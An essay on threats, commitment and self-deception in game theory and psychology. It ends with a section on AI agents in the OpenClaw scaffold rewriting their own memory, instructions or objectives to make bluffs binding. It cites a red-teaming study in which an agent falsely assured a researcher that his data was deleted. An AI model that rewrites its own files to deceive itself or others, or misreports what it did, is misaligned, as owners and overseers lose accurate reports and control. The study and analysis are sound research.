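However, a bluffer who said the same words to the same children would look just as foolish if she backed down. The mother's commitment comes from what she said and how much she minds embarrassment. Her sincerity adds only whatever she would feel at letting herself down. In the toxin puzzle, Kavka mentions strange people who take such pride in promises to themselves that they never release themselves from one, and he tells the reader that "you" are not among them. A private resolution would bind such a person, but most of us can find an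 excuse to break one, and having already paid for a beach house gives the mother a good excuse.

The deluded mother's belief that the beach will be cold and crowded is the one that most plausibly leads to the act, because a blow doesn't change how cold the water is. Her error, like the dose of the pill, has to be the right size. She must think the beach is between 4 and 10 points worse than it is, so that it still seems worth visiting with well-behaved children.

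But she also has a new reason to question this belief. Before the blow, a gloomy view of the beach made her threat more convincing. Now it is all that keeps her from a swim, and she would be delighted to be wrong. If she formed the belief by noticing only the clouds, she may now abandon it by noticing only the gaps between them. The belief commits her if she has no chance to check it or is too sure of it to want to, but it never committed her if one look at the sky is enough to change her mind.

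So believing that she will turn round usually doesn't commit the mother to doing it. She needs a motive for turning round that, after the boy has hit his sister, is still stronger than her wish to drive on. That motive could come from a drug, new habits, the influence of other people, a rule for making decisions that she really follows, a strong enough fear of looking foolish, or a mistake about the beach that she won't correct in time. If her only motive was to make the boy behave, she loses it when he hits his sister, and her threat was self-deceived even if she made it sincerely.

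## Anger, honour and other changed preferences as commitments

The easiest way for the mother to still want to carry out her threat after her son hits his sister is to lose her temper. Anger changes what she wants, unlike the beliefs and resolutions she might try to give herself on the motorway. Even if she has no opinion beforehand about what she will do, when he hits his sister she would rather turn round than drive on.

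Suppose that anger makes turning round worth 5 points more to her after a blow.

| After the boy hits his sister | Calm mother | Angry mother |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 4 | 4 |
| Turn round | 0 | 5 |

Turning round is now worth 5 points to her and driving on 4, so her threat is real. Any anger worth more than 4 points would be enough. The pill that spoiled the beach had to be the right strength because it took effect whether or not the boy behaved. Anger set off only by a blow leaves a peaceful day worth the full 10, so it cannot be too strong for this purpose, but it can fade too soon. If it starts at 8 points and fades by a point a minute, she will turn round only if she reaches an exit in less than four minutes.

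### Emotions as guarantors

In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1987) named the idea that an emotion people cannot control may work like a contract, making them carry out a threat or promise that self-interest would lead them to drop. In *The Affections and the Passions*, Hirshleifer (1993) distinguishes affections, which are steady goodwill or ill will towards particular people, from passions, which are responses to friendly or unfriendly acts. He thinks either can induce a self-interested person to cooperate, within limits, and examines *King Lear* as a case where benevolence fails.

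The mother's affection for her son weakens her threat. Suppose each point he gains or loses counts half as much to her as one of her own. Driving on after a blow is then worth 4 + 3 = 7 to her, and turning round is worth 0 − 3 = −3. She would need more than 10 points of anger, rather than more than 4, to turn round.

Robert Frank, another economist, made the fullest case for emotions as commitments in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In one of his examples, Smith covets Jones's $200 leather briefcase. If Smith steals it, Jones can get it back by going to court, but he will lose $300 in earnings that day. Going to court would leave him $100 worse off than letting the matter drop, so Smith can safely steal the briefcase if Jones cares only about money. But if Smith knows that Jones would go to court out of outrage, he won't steal it, and Jones keeps both the briefcase and the day's pay.

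According to *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017), Frank also argued that natural selection shaped love, sympathy, jealousy and rage to work as internal commitment devices.

People do seem to have passions of this kind. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of some money, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, yet many people refuse low offers from strangers they will never meet again. Sally Blount (1995) found that responders refuse less often when a computer generates the offer. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) found that responders refuse an unequal split less often when the proposer's only alternative was a worse offer. Anger at what the proposer did would explain these differences, since a fixed dislike of getting less than other people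 would not vary with who made the offer or what else they could have offered.

Making a threat may even help produce the anger needed to carry it out. In *Credible Threats* (2025), a stated threat works through frustration and anger. If the mother says nothing, for example, she expects a payoff of 4 and gets it. If she makes the threat and expects the boy to obey, she expects 10, but after the blow she can get at most 4. The disappointment may make her angry enough to turn round. A bluffer who was sure her son would believe her would be just as disappointed, which may be why some mothers end up carrying out threats they thought were bluffs.

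### Commitments that nobody decides to make

Schelling's short 1978 paper "Altruism, Meanness, and Other Potentially Strategic Behaviors" extended his argument about bargaining to people's characters. A mean streak may benefit the person who has it, provided others know about it. He returned to the subject in "Commitment: Deliberate versus Involuntary" (2001), which lists filing suit, taking a public position, speeding up before an intersection and becoming obsessed as ways to commit oneself. The house buyer who bet against himself committed himself deliberately, whereas people mostly don't choose their tempers.

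Not having chosen her temper gives the mother some advantages. The seller could pay a third party to release the buyer from his bet, but no one can release the mother from her temper. She also avoids the toxin puzzle, because the blow itself gives her a reason to carry out her intention. On the other hand, she cannot acquire a temper just for the drive to the beach, and if she already has one, she will also have it on the way home from school.

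*Emotions as strategic signals*, a review article about Frank, is more skeptical. It reads him as accepting a version of Gauthier's view that a rational person may keep a commitment against her interests, and it rejects that view. This objection seems less damaging to me in the simple case of the angry mother, because under Gauthier's rule she must turn round although she would rather drive on, whereas an angry mother would rather turn round.

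The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, in *Evolution and the Capacity for Commitment* (2001), contrasts contracts, in which both parties agree to give up options, with commitments that have a less tangible basis, such as a promise of lifelong love or a threat of murder. He calls a commitment subjective when keeping it depends on emotions and concern for reputation. Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, object that reputation lies outside the person, so commitments that depend on it belong with contracts. They call a commitment subjective only if the person values the act for itself and would suffer nothing worse than bad feelings for abandoning it. In an objective commitment, the person has raised the external penalty for changing course or removed the alternatives.

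They illustrate the difference with men who plan suicide attacks. A man who wants only to benefit his family isn't committed in their sense, because he would give up the plan if he found a better way to help them. A man who is outraged and feels that his enemies have stained his honor has a subjective commitment, though he may falter at the critical moment. They think a man is more reliable still if he has recorded a video announcing his plan, since he and his family would be ostracized if he backed out.

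Honour can create a subjective or an objective commitment. A mother who would be ashamed to break her word even if her children had forgotten it has a subjective commitment, while one who minds only what they will say has an objective one. Shame, like the fear of looking foolish, makes driving on worse rather than making turning round better, so a mother who turns round out of shame doesn't enjoy it. She feels this shame only if she made the threat, so she can choose when to commit herself. Frank similarly suggested that making a promise can activate a commitment.

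### A temper that does not show

The boy cannot respond to his mother's temper unless he knows about it. Her anger comes only after the blow, so beforehand he has to judge from her face, her voice or what she did on earlier drives. Let *q* now stand for the chance that he recognizes her temper in time. If he does, he behaves and she gets 10. If he doesn't, he takes her for a mother who will drive on, hits his sister, and finds himself on the way home. In the original payoffs she then gets 0. On average she gets

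10*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 10*q*.

A calm mother whom nobody believes gets 4. A mother with a temper does better than that only if 10*q* is more than 4, so the boy has to recognize her temper more than 40% of the time.

The angry mother would not notice the problem, because turning round feels worth 5 to her at the time. If she counts that satisfaction, her average payoff is 10*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 5*q*, which is always more than 4.

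| Chance that the boy recognizes her temper | Average in the original payoffs | Average counting satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 |
| 40% | 4 | 7 |
| 70% | 7 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

Hirshleifer insists on judging emotions by the original payoffs. He argues that emotional people can survive in competition with rational, self-interested ones only if their emotions bring them material gains as well as good feelings. A mother wondering, before the holiday, whether she would be better off with a temper should look at the original payoffs too.

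### Which preferences would spread

Economists have studied this competition with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In this approach, people act on their preferences, their actions determine their material success, and the preferences of the more successful people spread. Success may mean having more children or more imitators.

In the ultimatum game, responders who refuse low offers do better than others only if proposers can see that they will refuse. Suppose proposers care only about money. If they can see the lowest offer each responder will accept, they will offer exactly that, so responders who insist on more get more, and insistence spreads. If they cannot see it, stubborn responders get the same offers as everyone else and lose money whenever they refuse one, so insistence dies out.

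Güth and Yaari's result extends beyond bargaining. According to Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel (2007) showed that it holds in all but exceptional cases. Some departure from caring only about one's own material payoff usually helps, because other people adjust their behavior to it. To do so, they need some idea of what one's preferences are.

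Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) varied how well people can see each other's preferences. If people always or nearly always see them, only efficient outcomes can last. An outcome is efficient if no other strategy, used by everyone, would make everyone more successful. In an inefficient population, a few newcomers could recognize one another and cooperate among themselves while treating everyone else as usual, and so do better than the rest.

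When preferences are hidden, such newcomers cannot recognize one another. Any outcome that lasts must then be a Nash equilibrium in the original payoffs, so nobody could gain materially by changing only their own behaviour. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018), which allows for separate populations such as mothers and sons, finds that this still holds for outcomes without randomizing when people can almost never see preferences. But efficiency still matters as long as there is any chance of seeing them.

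A hidden temper can survive for a while if enough other mothers have one to deter the boys. Suppose 60% of mothers have a temper and boys cannot tell which. The boys then behave, and calm mothers get 10 too, just as a bluffer does when most adults mean what they say. Now suppose one boy in a hundred hits his sister anyway. Mothers with a temper then average 9.90, while calm mothers, who drive on, average 9.94. If the more successful type slowly spreads, tempers become rarer until fewer than half of mothers have one. Every boy then hits his sister, and mothers with a temper get 0 while calm mothers get 4. If boys could see which mothers were calm, only the sons of calm mothers would hit their sisters, and mothers with a temper would keep their advantage.

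These models take the visibility of preferences as given, but Heller and Mohlin let the ability to conceal them evolve too. Each person in their model has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and a higher level uses more resources. When two people of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one may deceive the other. If she does, she sees his preferences and can make him believe anything she likes about what she will do. Otherwise, they see each other's preferences.

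Heller and Mohlin find that, except in special games, only efficient outcomes can last. Even an efficient outcome lasts only if the most that anyone could gain by departing from it is no larger than the effective cost of deception. This is the cost of being sophisticated divided by the chance of deceiving an unsophisticated person, taken at whichever level makes it lowest. (The result also requires that people have some way of punishing one another.)

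Suppose two partners get 8 each if both keep their promises, while one who breaks his promise to an honest partner gets 10, a gain of 2. If the sophistication he needs to deceive his partner costs 1 and works a quarter of the time, the effective cost is 1/0.25 = 4, which is more than the gain, and honesty can last. If it works 80% of the time, the effective cost is 1/0.8 = 1.25, which is less than the gain, and deceivers can invade, breaking their promises while benefiting from the trust that honest people have earned.

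We learn less from the theory about threats. The mother and the boy get 10 between them if he behaves, and also 10 if he hits his sister and they drive on. If everyone plays both parts equally often, a population of fearsome mothers and good boys passes Heller and Mohlin's test, but so does a population of resigned mothers and bad boys, because no one in either would gain by deviating. So tempers could last once they were common, but the efficiency result gives no reason to expect them to become common. To explain how they could, we have to go back to whether a boy can recognize the occasional mother who has a temper.

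The models also rely on strong assumptions. Heller and Mohlin stress that their results depend heavily on what they assume people see when nobody is deceiving anybody. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* criticizes models of this type for assuming that people always play a Nash equilibrium given their preferences, which artificially limits the strategies they can use. And most of the models match people at random. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) instead lets people choose whom to deal with. Purely selfish preferences can fail there, and so can preferences for the greatest joint payoff, because people with the latter may accept a bad share. A reputation for anger could be a handicap there too, since a buyer, for example, can avoid a seller who throws tantrums.

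### Whether people can spot a disposition

Frank tested the crucial assumption with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in "The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation" (1993). Participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Strangers first talked in small groups, for about half an hour in the main versions, and some could discuss the game and make promises. Each participant then chose privately whether to cooperate with each of the others in the group and predicted what each of them would do.

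About 74% of the choices were to cooperate. People were right 81% of the time when they predicted that someone would cooperate, and 57% of the time when they predicted that someone would defect. If they had picked defectors at random, they could have expected to be right 26% of the time.

It follows from these figures that about 89% of cooperators passed for cooperators, and so did about 60% of defectors. Suppose boys could recognize a temper equally well, and behaved whenever they thought they saw one. A mother with a real temper would get

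0.89 × 10 + 0.11 × 0 = 8.9,

and a calm mother who pretended to have one would get

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6.

The real temper does better here. But if boys were only as good as the judges in Bond and DePaulo's studies of lying, who believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies, the real temper would bring 6.1 and the pretence 7.18. In general, if a pretender is convincing with probability *m*, a real temper does better only when

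*q* > 0.4 + 0.6*m*.

If nobody can pretend, a real temper has to show 40% of the time, as before. If pretenders are convincing half the time, it has to show 70% of the time. More pretenders also give boys more reason to doubt an angry face, just as self-deceived mothers gave them reason to doubt a calm one.

Frank and his colleagues may not have measured people's ability to read a disposition. A pleasant conversation might have made two people like each other, cooperate and expect cooperation in return, even if neither was especially cooperative with anyone else. Later experiments avoid some of this difficulty. Boris van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) showed people photographs of players taken before an ultimatum game. From the photographs alone, people did better than chance at guessing which players had refused an unfair offer. This task is closer to recognizing a temper, though doing better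 than chance may still leave a boy well short of 70%.

Reed and DeScioli review an experiment in which they filmed people talking before a prisoner's dilemma and coded their facial movements. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, whether or not their smiles involved the muscle around the eye that usually marks a genuine smile. Their partners did not reliably respond by cooperating, perhaps because they distrusted the smiles, or because they believed them and saw a chance to take advantage.

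*The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* is the original report on anger. Proposers in a one-dollar ultimatum game received a written demand and watched a short film of the responder's face before making their offer. Some demands were for half the money, which was a credible threat because people often refuse less. Others were for 70%. Proposers offered more in response to the 70% demand if the face was angry than if it was neutral, but the expression made no difference when the demand was for half. An angry face therefore seems to work by making a doubtful threat more credible, rather than by frightening people in general.

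However, the responder in the films was an actress. The researchers had trained her to look angry or neutral and had written her demands. The experiment shows that an angry face persuades people even when the expression is posed.

Past behavior is harder to fake than a facial expression. In Fehr and Fischbacher's 2003 ultimatum game, some proposers could see which offers a responder had accepted from other people. Responders held out for more when proposers could see their record, so some were evidently building a reputation for being tougher than they were. But they also refused some offers when their record was hidden, so part of their toughness was probably real.

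Frank had argued that keeping up a pretence over many encounters takes too much effort and concentration. Fessler and Quintelier reply that spies manage it when the stakes are high enough. They add that people have already made the sacrifices needed to build a good reputation by the time a large temptation appears, so a long record of honesty in small matters is a poor guide to what someone will do in a large one. A boy whose mother has turned back from the supermarket three times therefore can't be sure that she will turn back from the beach. Fessler and Quintelier conclude that signals of subjective commitment are generally less reliable than signals of objective commitment, because other people can inspect a contract more easily than a feeling. Signals of objective commitment can still be faked, since a driver in a game of chicken who throws a steering wheel out of the window may have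 a spare.

### Real threats and credible ones

A changed preference, such as a temper, can make the mother willing to carry out her threat without convincing anyone that she will. If she has instead deceived herself into believing she will carry it out, she may convince others but still back down.

| | The boy believes her | The boy does not believe her |
|---|---|---|
| She has a temper | 10 | 0 |
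| She only believes that she will turn round | 10 | 4 |

If both mothers are equally convincing, the self-deceived one does better on a single drive. On a later drive, the boy who went home has a good reason to believe his mother, and the boy who went swimming has a good reason not to.

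## What a sincere threat costs when it fails

In the car, only the mother can bind herself, but when both sides can, each may do so before learning that the other has. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter in the culture where "cross my heart" is absolutely binding. The oath takes effect when the writer signs it, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. The buyer signs and posts "$16,000, cross my heart", but the seller has already signed "$19,000, cross my heart", and the letters cross in the post.

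If the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer and $15,000 to the seller, any price in between would have suited them both. By not trading, they lost $5,000 between them, although neither lied and each was right about what he himself would do. If one of them had been bluffing, he could have read the other's letter and accepted his terms.

A bargainer who cannot receive messages has an advantage if the other bargainer knows it. No letter can stop him from swearing an oath, so the other must not swear one if they are to avoid a stalemate. But a single oath can also ruin a sale. A buyer who swears to pay no more than $14,000 because he wrongly believes the seller would accept it loses the house.

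### Dividing ten

A simpler example shows how often such collisions might happen. Two parties, A and B, have 10 to divide. If neither binds itself, they take 5 each. If only one binds itself, it gets 8 and the other settles for 2. If both bind themselves, neither gets anything. The first number in each cell is A's share.

| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
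| A binds itself | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each must choose without seeing what the other has done. Write *b* for the probability that the other party binds itself. Binding oneself is then worth 8(1 − *b*) on average, and staying flexible is worth

5(1 − *b*) + 2*b* = 5 − 3*b*.

Binding oneself and staying flexible have the same expected payoff when *b*, the probability that the other party binds itself, is 0.6. Binding has the higher expected payoff when *b* is below 0.6, and flexibility does when it is above. So if the parties are alike and nothing indicates which should give way, they are in equilibrium when each binds itself with probability 0.6.

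| Outcome | Chance | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Neither binds itself | 16% | 5 and 5 |
| Only one does | 48% | 8 and 2 |
| Both do | 36% | 0 and 0 |

When both parties can use the tactic, each expects 3.2, less than the 5 each would have received if both had stayed flexible. A party gets 8 from the tactic if the other can't use it.

Biologists call this the Hawk-Dove game, in which Hawks fight until they win or are injured, and Doves retreat if attacked. In the division example, each party is guaranteed 2 by staying flexible, so they compete for the other 6. If a Hawk that loses a fight also loses 10 from injury, the shares exactly match those in the table. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) credits the game with explaining why animals with sharp horns or teeth seldom kill one another.

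The parties can avoid stalemates if they have a rule about who gives way. For example, if whoever arrives first may claim the 8, and both can see who that was, each will get 8 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 5. They can also try to prevent anyone from committing. Schelling suggests that negotiators who fear a stalemate may agree to keep their talks secret, because a government cannot stake its reputation on a demand the public never hears about.

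Once they are stuck, both want to undo the commitments, since even 2 is better than nothing, but each would prefer that the other be released. Schelling warns that they may still be unable to cooperate. Someone outside the dispute, such as an AI agent's owner, can sometimes release one of them.

### Finding out too late

A bluffer who meets a committed opponent can take the 2. Similarly, the bluffing mother drives on after a blow and gets 4, while the committed mother turns round and gets 0.

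These games leave out a drawback of retreating. Schelling points out that a concession may expose an earlier commitment as a fraud and make the other side doubt the next one. He advises having an excuse, preferably a new interpretation of the original threat that the other side can accept. A bluffer can prepare one in advance, such as "I meant if you hit her *hard*." A sincere mother sees no need for an excuse, and she may avoid leaving herself one because a loophole that her son can see weakens the threat. Her son may have to supply the excuse himself, by saying that the hit was an accident.

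The self-deceived mother will also drive on, but she doesn't know this when she decides whether to make the threat. Suppose the threat has only a 20% chance of working.

| | If she would drive on | If she would turn round |
|---|---|---|
| She makes the threat | 5.2 | 2 |
| She keeps quiet | 4 | 4 |

A mother who wrongly thinks she would turn round will keep quiet and miss the 1.2 points that the threat would have gained her on average. A mother who wrongly thinks she is bluffing does worse, because she will make the threat and lose 2 points on average. An angry mother may not know whether she is bluffing until her son has hit his sister, and by then she can't withdraw the threat.

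Two self-deceived parties who both demand 8 could still reach a deal if one realized in time that it would rather give way. But each expects the other to concede first, and waiting may leave them worse off.

### Lawsuits between sincere people

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied this kind of waiting in a simulated lawsuit. Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the version in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). A motorcyclist is suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and privately predict how much a judge who read the same material awarded. They then have 30 minutes to settle, and each pays $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes they fail to agree. If they don't settle, the driver pays the judge's award of $30,560.

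The researchers paid participants $1 for every $10,000 in the case. A plaintiff who held out to the end received $3.06 from the judge and owed the lawyers $2.50, which left him with 56 cents. If he had settled for the same amount at once, he would have kept all $3.06.

Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the testimony, and others only after they had read it and made their predictions. Pairs who knew their sides from the start settled less often. Autor notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis accounted for differences in how the two sides saw the case. This suggests that people became stubborn because they had read the testimony as plaintiffs or defendants, not merely because they had a side to defend.

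The size of this effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis, which weighed the original finding against the new data, favored the hypothesis of no effect. They still call their replication successful, partly because people who knew their sides early again gave more weight to the legal arguments that helped them, and this bias accounted for the whole drop in settlements.

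In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tried to remove the bias. They gave the same case to 49 pairs of business students and asked about half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The students' course grades depended on the result.

| | Ordinary instructions (26 pairs) | Listed their weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
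| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine pairs failed in one group and one in the other, so the exact percentages mean little. The instructions also told students that the judge's ruling often disappoints people, and some may have taken this as a hint to settle. But in earlier work, Babcock and colleagues found that telling people about the bias made no difference by itself, because people expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

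These litigants resemble the deluded mother who thinks the beach will be cold and crowded. They misjudge what they will get from going to court, not their own resolve. A plaintiff who expects the judge to award him $60,000 would not say he is threatening to go to court. In Schelling's terms, he is giving a warning, because he thinks he would gain from a trial. His commitment is real until he learns the judge's decision, and by then he has already paid the lawyers.

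*Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining* analyzes a similar problem in the ultimatum game. In its model, bargaining breaks down because some proposers do not understand their own bias. A proposer who knew he tended to favor himself could allow for it, just as a bluffer can allow for his own bluff.

Something similar may happen in strikes. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that the more biased two negotiators were about what was fair, the longer their simulated strikes lasted. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which linked such biases to failed negotiations. Autor cautions that the field study was not an experiment and that the negotiators' survey answers may have been strategic.

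### When overconfidence pays

Johnson and Fowler offer a model in which sincere misjudgment survives, although we might expect evolution or experience to have removed something so harmful. Two individuals want the same prize, and each claims it if he thinks he is the stronger. Each sees his rival's strength only roughly and may also misjudge his own. If only one claims the prize, he gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, both are harmed, and the stronger one wins.

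When errors in judging a rival follow a bell curve, overconfidence takes over the population if the prize is worth more than about 0.7 times the cost of a fight, and underconfidence takes over if it is worth less. Accurate self-assessment is stable only exactly at that threshold. If the winner's cost is only a fifth of the loser's, a prize worth 0.45 times the loser's cost is enough to favor overconfidence.

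In Johnson and Fowler's model, overconfidence helps because it stops people from walking away from fights they would win, and because it leads them to claim prizes that a stronger rival is sometimes too cautious to claim. Rivals cannot see how confident anyone is, so the benefit doesn't come from making a bluff more convincing, and the model gives a reason for self-deception that doesn't depend on Trivers's.

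The model probably makes boldness look better than it is. In it, nobody gets the prize if neither individual claims it, whereas two flexible bargainers would share the 10. Ramírez and Marshall (2015) try to correct this in *Self-deception can evolve under appropriate costs*. They also object that Johnson and Fowler's contestants ignore the value of the prize and the cost of fighting when they decide. In their version, an owner already holds the prize when a challenger arrives, and the owner fights only if he expects to gain from it.

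They first assume that challengers always fight. If the prize is worth five times the cost of a fight, an owner should fight whenever he has more than a 20% chance of winning. But he can only estimate his chances, and an unbiased owner fights some stronger challengers and loses. He would do better to underrate himself slightly. When owners judge challengers imprecisely, underconfidence is best if the prize is worth more than twice the cost, and overconfidence is best if it is worth between one and two times the cost. So a very valuable prize favors underconfidence when challengers never back down, which is nearly the reverse of Johnson and Fowler's result.

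Ramírez and Marshall then let individuals look stronger than they are. They penalize false displays of strength, and add a further penalty when an individual displays more strength than it believes it has, to represent Trivers's idea that conscious deception takes effort. In simulations of 500 individuals over 5,000 generations, individuals came to believe roughly what they displayed when the prize was large compared with the loss from a fight and strength was hard to judge.

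This shows that Trivers's theory can work even when a failed deception leads to a fight, which some of his critics had doubted. However, the model assumes that conscious deception is a serious handicap, and the experiments on whether sincerity persuades suggest that the handicap is often small.

### Who pays for a war

Trivers thinks self-deception plays a large part in starting misguided wars. He adds that other people tend to suffer most of the harm from our self-deception, while we keep any benefits. This makes commitment more tempting for a leader than for the people he leads.

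Suppose the two parties dividing 10 are countries, and that they go to war if both bind themselves. Their people get 0 from a war, but each leader stays safe and keeps his office, which is worth 1 to him. Binding his country is then worth 8(1 − *b*) + *b* to a leader, which equals the value of not binding it, 5 − 3*b*, when *b* is 0.75. The chance of war rises from 36% to about 56%. If a war were worth 2 to each leader, he would lose nothing by binding his country even when the other side had bound itself, and both leaders would always bind.

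Johnson and Fowler suggest that people may have inherited their overconfidence from a time when they had less to lose in a fight relative to what they could win. They also expect biases to be strongest where rivals are hardest to judge, as in dealings with distant countries or new enemies. Writers have blamed overconfidence for the First World War, Vietnam and Iraq, but the record overrepresents failures, because historians have much less to explain when a rival backs down from an overconfident leader. As Johnson and Fowler point out, overconfidence may help on average and attract attention only when it leads to disaster.

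### The price of never committing

A party could avoid all these failures by never binding itself. But if its counterpart knows this, the counterpart will bind itself every time and take 8, leaving the flexible party with 2. That is less than the 3.2 it could expect in the equilibrium where both sometimes bind themselves. The flexible party does worse only because its policy is known. If nobody knew, and others still bound themselves 60% of the time, it would also expect 3.2.

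A party that cannot bind itself also cannot make convincing promises. Schelling observes that corporations have a legal right to be sued, without which they would have trouble borrowing money. He also imagines a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise not to, and may even mean it, but the kidnapper can't rely on that. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something the kidnapper could use for blackmail, or commit an offense in front of the kidnapper if he has nothing to confess.

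Unlike binding demands, binding promises can be harmless when two people each make one before hearing of the other's. If Gauthier's two farmers each swear by letter to help with the other's harvest, both get their crops in. But when a promise is sincere and self-deceived, much of the cost falls on the person who relied on it. If a farmer means to return his neighbor's help, but finds once his own harvest is in that he would rather leave for Florida, the neighbor has helped him and gets no help in return.

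Schelling's remedy is to divide a large promise into small ones. Two people who each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does may both be tempted to cheat. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one small payment.

He recommends the same for threats. A donor's threat to end all foreign aid is hard to believe, but a threat to make a small cut for each misuse of the money is believable, or becomes so after the first few cuts. The mother could threaten to stop the car for ten minutes each time the boy hits his sister. The first stop would show them both that she meant it, and they could still get to the beach by lunchtime.

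## What an AI agent changes when it rewrites its prompt, memory or objective

People can rarely change their own dispositions quickly. The mother cannot acquire a temper for a single drive, and Kavka's lazy student had to enroll at a good college, hoping to pick up better habits. An AI agent might change its dispositions in seconds, because its behavior depends partly on text in files that it can edit.

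### How an agent is put together

The agent is built around a language model, a program that receives text and produces more text. Its output depends on that text and on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusted during training. Using the model does not change the weights, so the model by itself carries nothing over from one negotiation to the next.

A second program, called a scaffold, makes up for this. Before each reply, it assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model receives at once, including instructions, notes from earlier sessions and the latest messages. The model's output may include a request to use a tool, for example to send an email or add a line to a file. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The agent is the model and the scaffold together.

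OpenClaw is an open-source scaffold that keeps an agent's instructions and memory in plain text files. The owner picks a model and connects it to messaging apps, email and a computer. According to the *Agent runtime* page of OpenClaw's official documentation, AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona and boundaries, USER.md a profile of the owner, and MEMORY.md the long-term memory. The scaffold copies these files into the context, so the agent doesn't have to choose to read them.

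In February 2026 the scaffold did this on every turn, but according to later documentation it does so on the first turn of a new session, so an edit the owner makes mid-session may not affect the agent until the next one. The scaffold also shortens very long files, so part of a rulebook may never reach the model.

OpenClaw agents can act when nobody has written to them. By default the scaffold runs the model every 30 minutes with an instruction to go through a checklist, and an agent can also schedule jobs for particular times. So an agent that has threatened to do something on Friday has a way to act then.

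Much of the evidence on how such agents treat their own files comes from *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing six OpenClaw agents and trying to break them. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and their own virtual machines, and they could change any file in their workspaces, including their operating instructions.

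This setup was looser than OpenClaw's security advice allows, because it let several people talk to one agent. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out what could go wrong, so their cases do not show how often it would. They use words like "refused" only to describe what the agents visibly did, and make no claims about inner experience.

*How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), a dashboard that accompanies the study, counts 707 edits to text files by three of the agents over 22 days. Of these, 71 were to long-term memory.

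### Four things to change

Suppose an OpenClaw agent is bargaining for the house in Schelling's example. The house is worth $20,000 to the agent's owner, and the agent has instructions to buy at any price below that. The agent is bluffing when it tells the seller that it will walk away rather than pay more than $16,000. It could try to make the claim true by changing its memory, its instructions, its stated objective or its weights.

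| Change | What the agent alters | How the change reaches a later decision | How long it lasts | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes about facts and past events | The scaffold loads the notes, or the agent finds them by searching | Until someone edits the notes | The agent, its owner, or anyone who can persuade the agent |
| Instructions | Rules and persona | The scaffold loads them with each session or turn | Until someone edits the file | The same people |
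| Stated objective | The description of what counts as success | The same way as instructions | Until someone edits the file | The same people |
| Weights | The numbers that turn context into replies | They affect every reply | Until someone retrains the model or restores an old copy | Whoever controls the weights |

The first three changes are all edits to text and differ mainly in what the text is about. A change to the weights, by contrast, leaves no text for anyone to find.

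### Editing the notes

The agent could change its note of the house's value from $20,000 to $16,000. In the next session, the model would receive the new figure with no sign of the old one. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* says that the model remembers only what the agent has saved to disk and that "there is no hidden state". Changing the note would be a quick way to carry out Elster's plan to believe something and forget having planned it.

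But the old figure may also be stored elsewhere. An OpenClaw agent keeps daily notes, and the scaffold loads today's and yesterday's when the user starts a fresh session. The agent can search for older ones. The scaffold also stores transcripts of past sessions, and an optional setting lets the agent search those too. By default, a background process that OpenClaw calls "dreaming" copies useful material from recent notes into MEMORY.md. If the agent had written down the $20,000 in Tuesday's notes, this process might put the figure back in MEMORY.md.

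Information that an agent deletes from its files can also remain in the current conversation. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, the agent Ash published a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, demanded that it delete everything it had on them. Ash removed their names, email addresses and research descriptions from its files and assured him that the record was gone. A second researcher then caught Ash acknowledging in a private conversation that it knew Alex. The session's context still contained the whole exchange.

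An AI agent can really forget a conversation when a new session starts. Shortly after midnight, a researcher complained to an agent named Ash about lost emails. At 8:43 the next morning, he asked in another channel whether Ash remembered their conversation. Ash said it didn't and asked him to remind it. He pasted in the transcript, and Ash apologized for the mistakes it found there.

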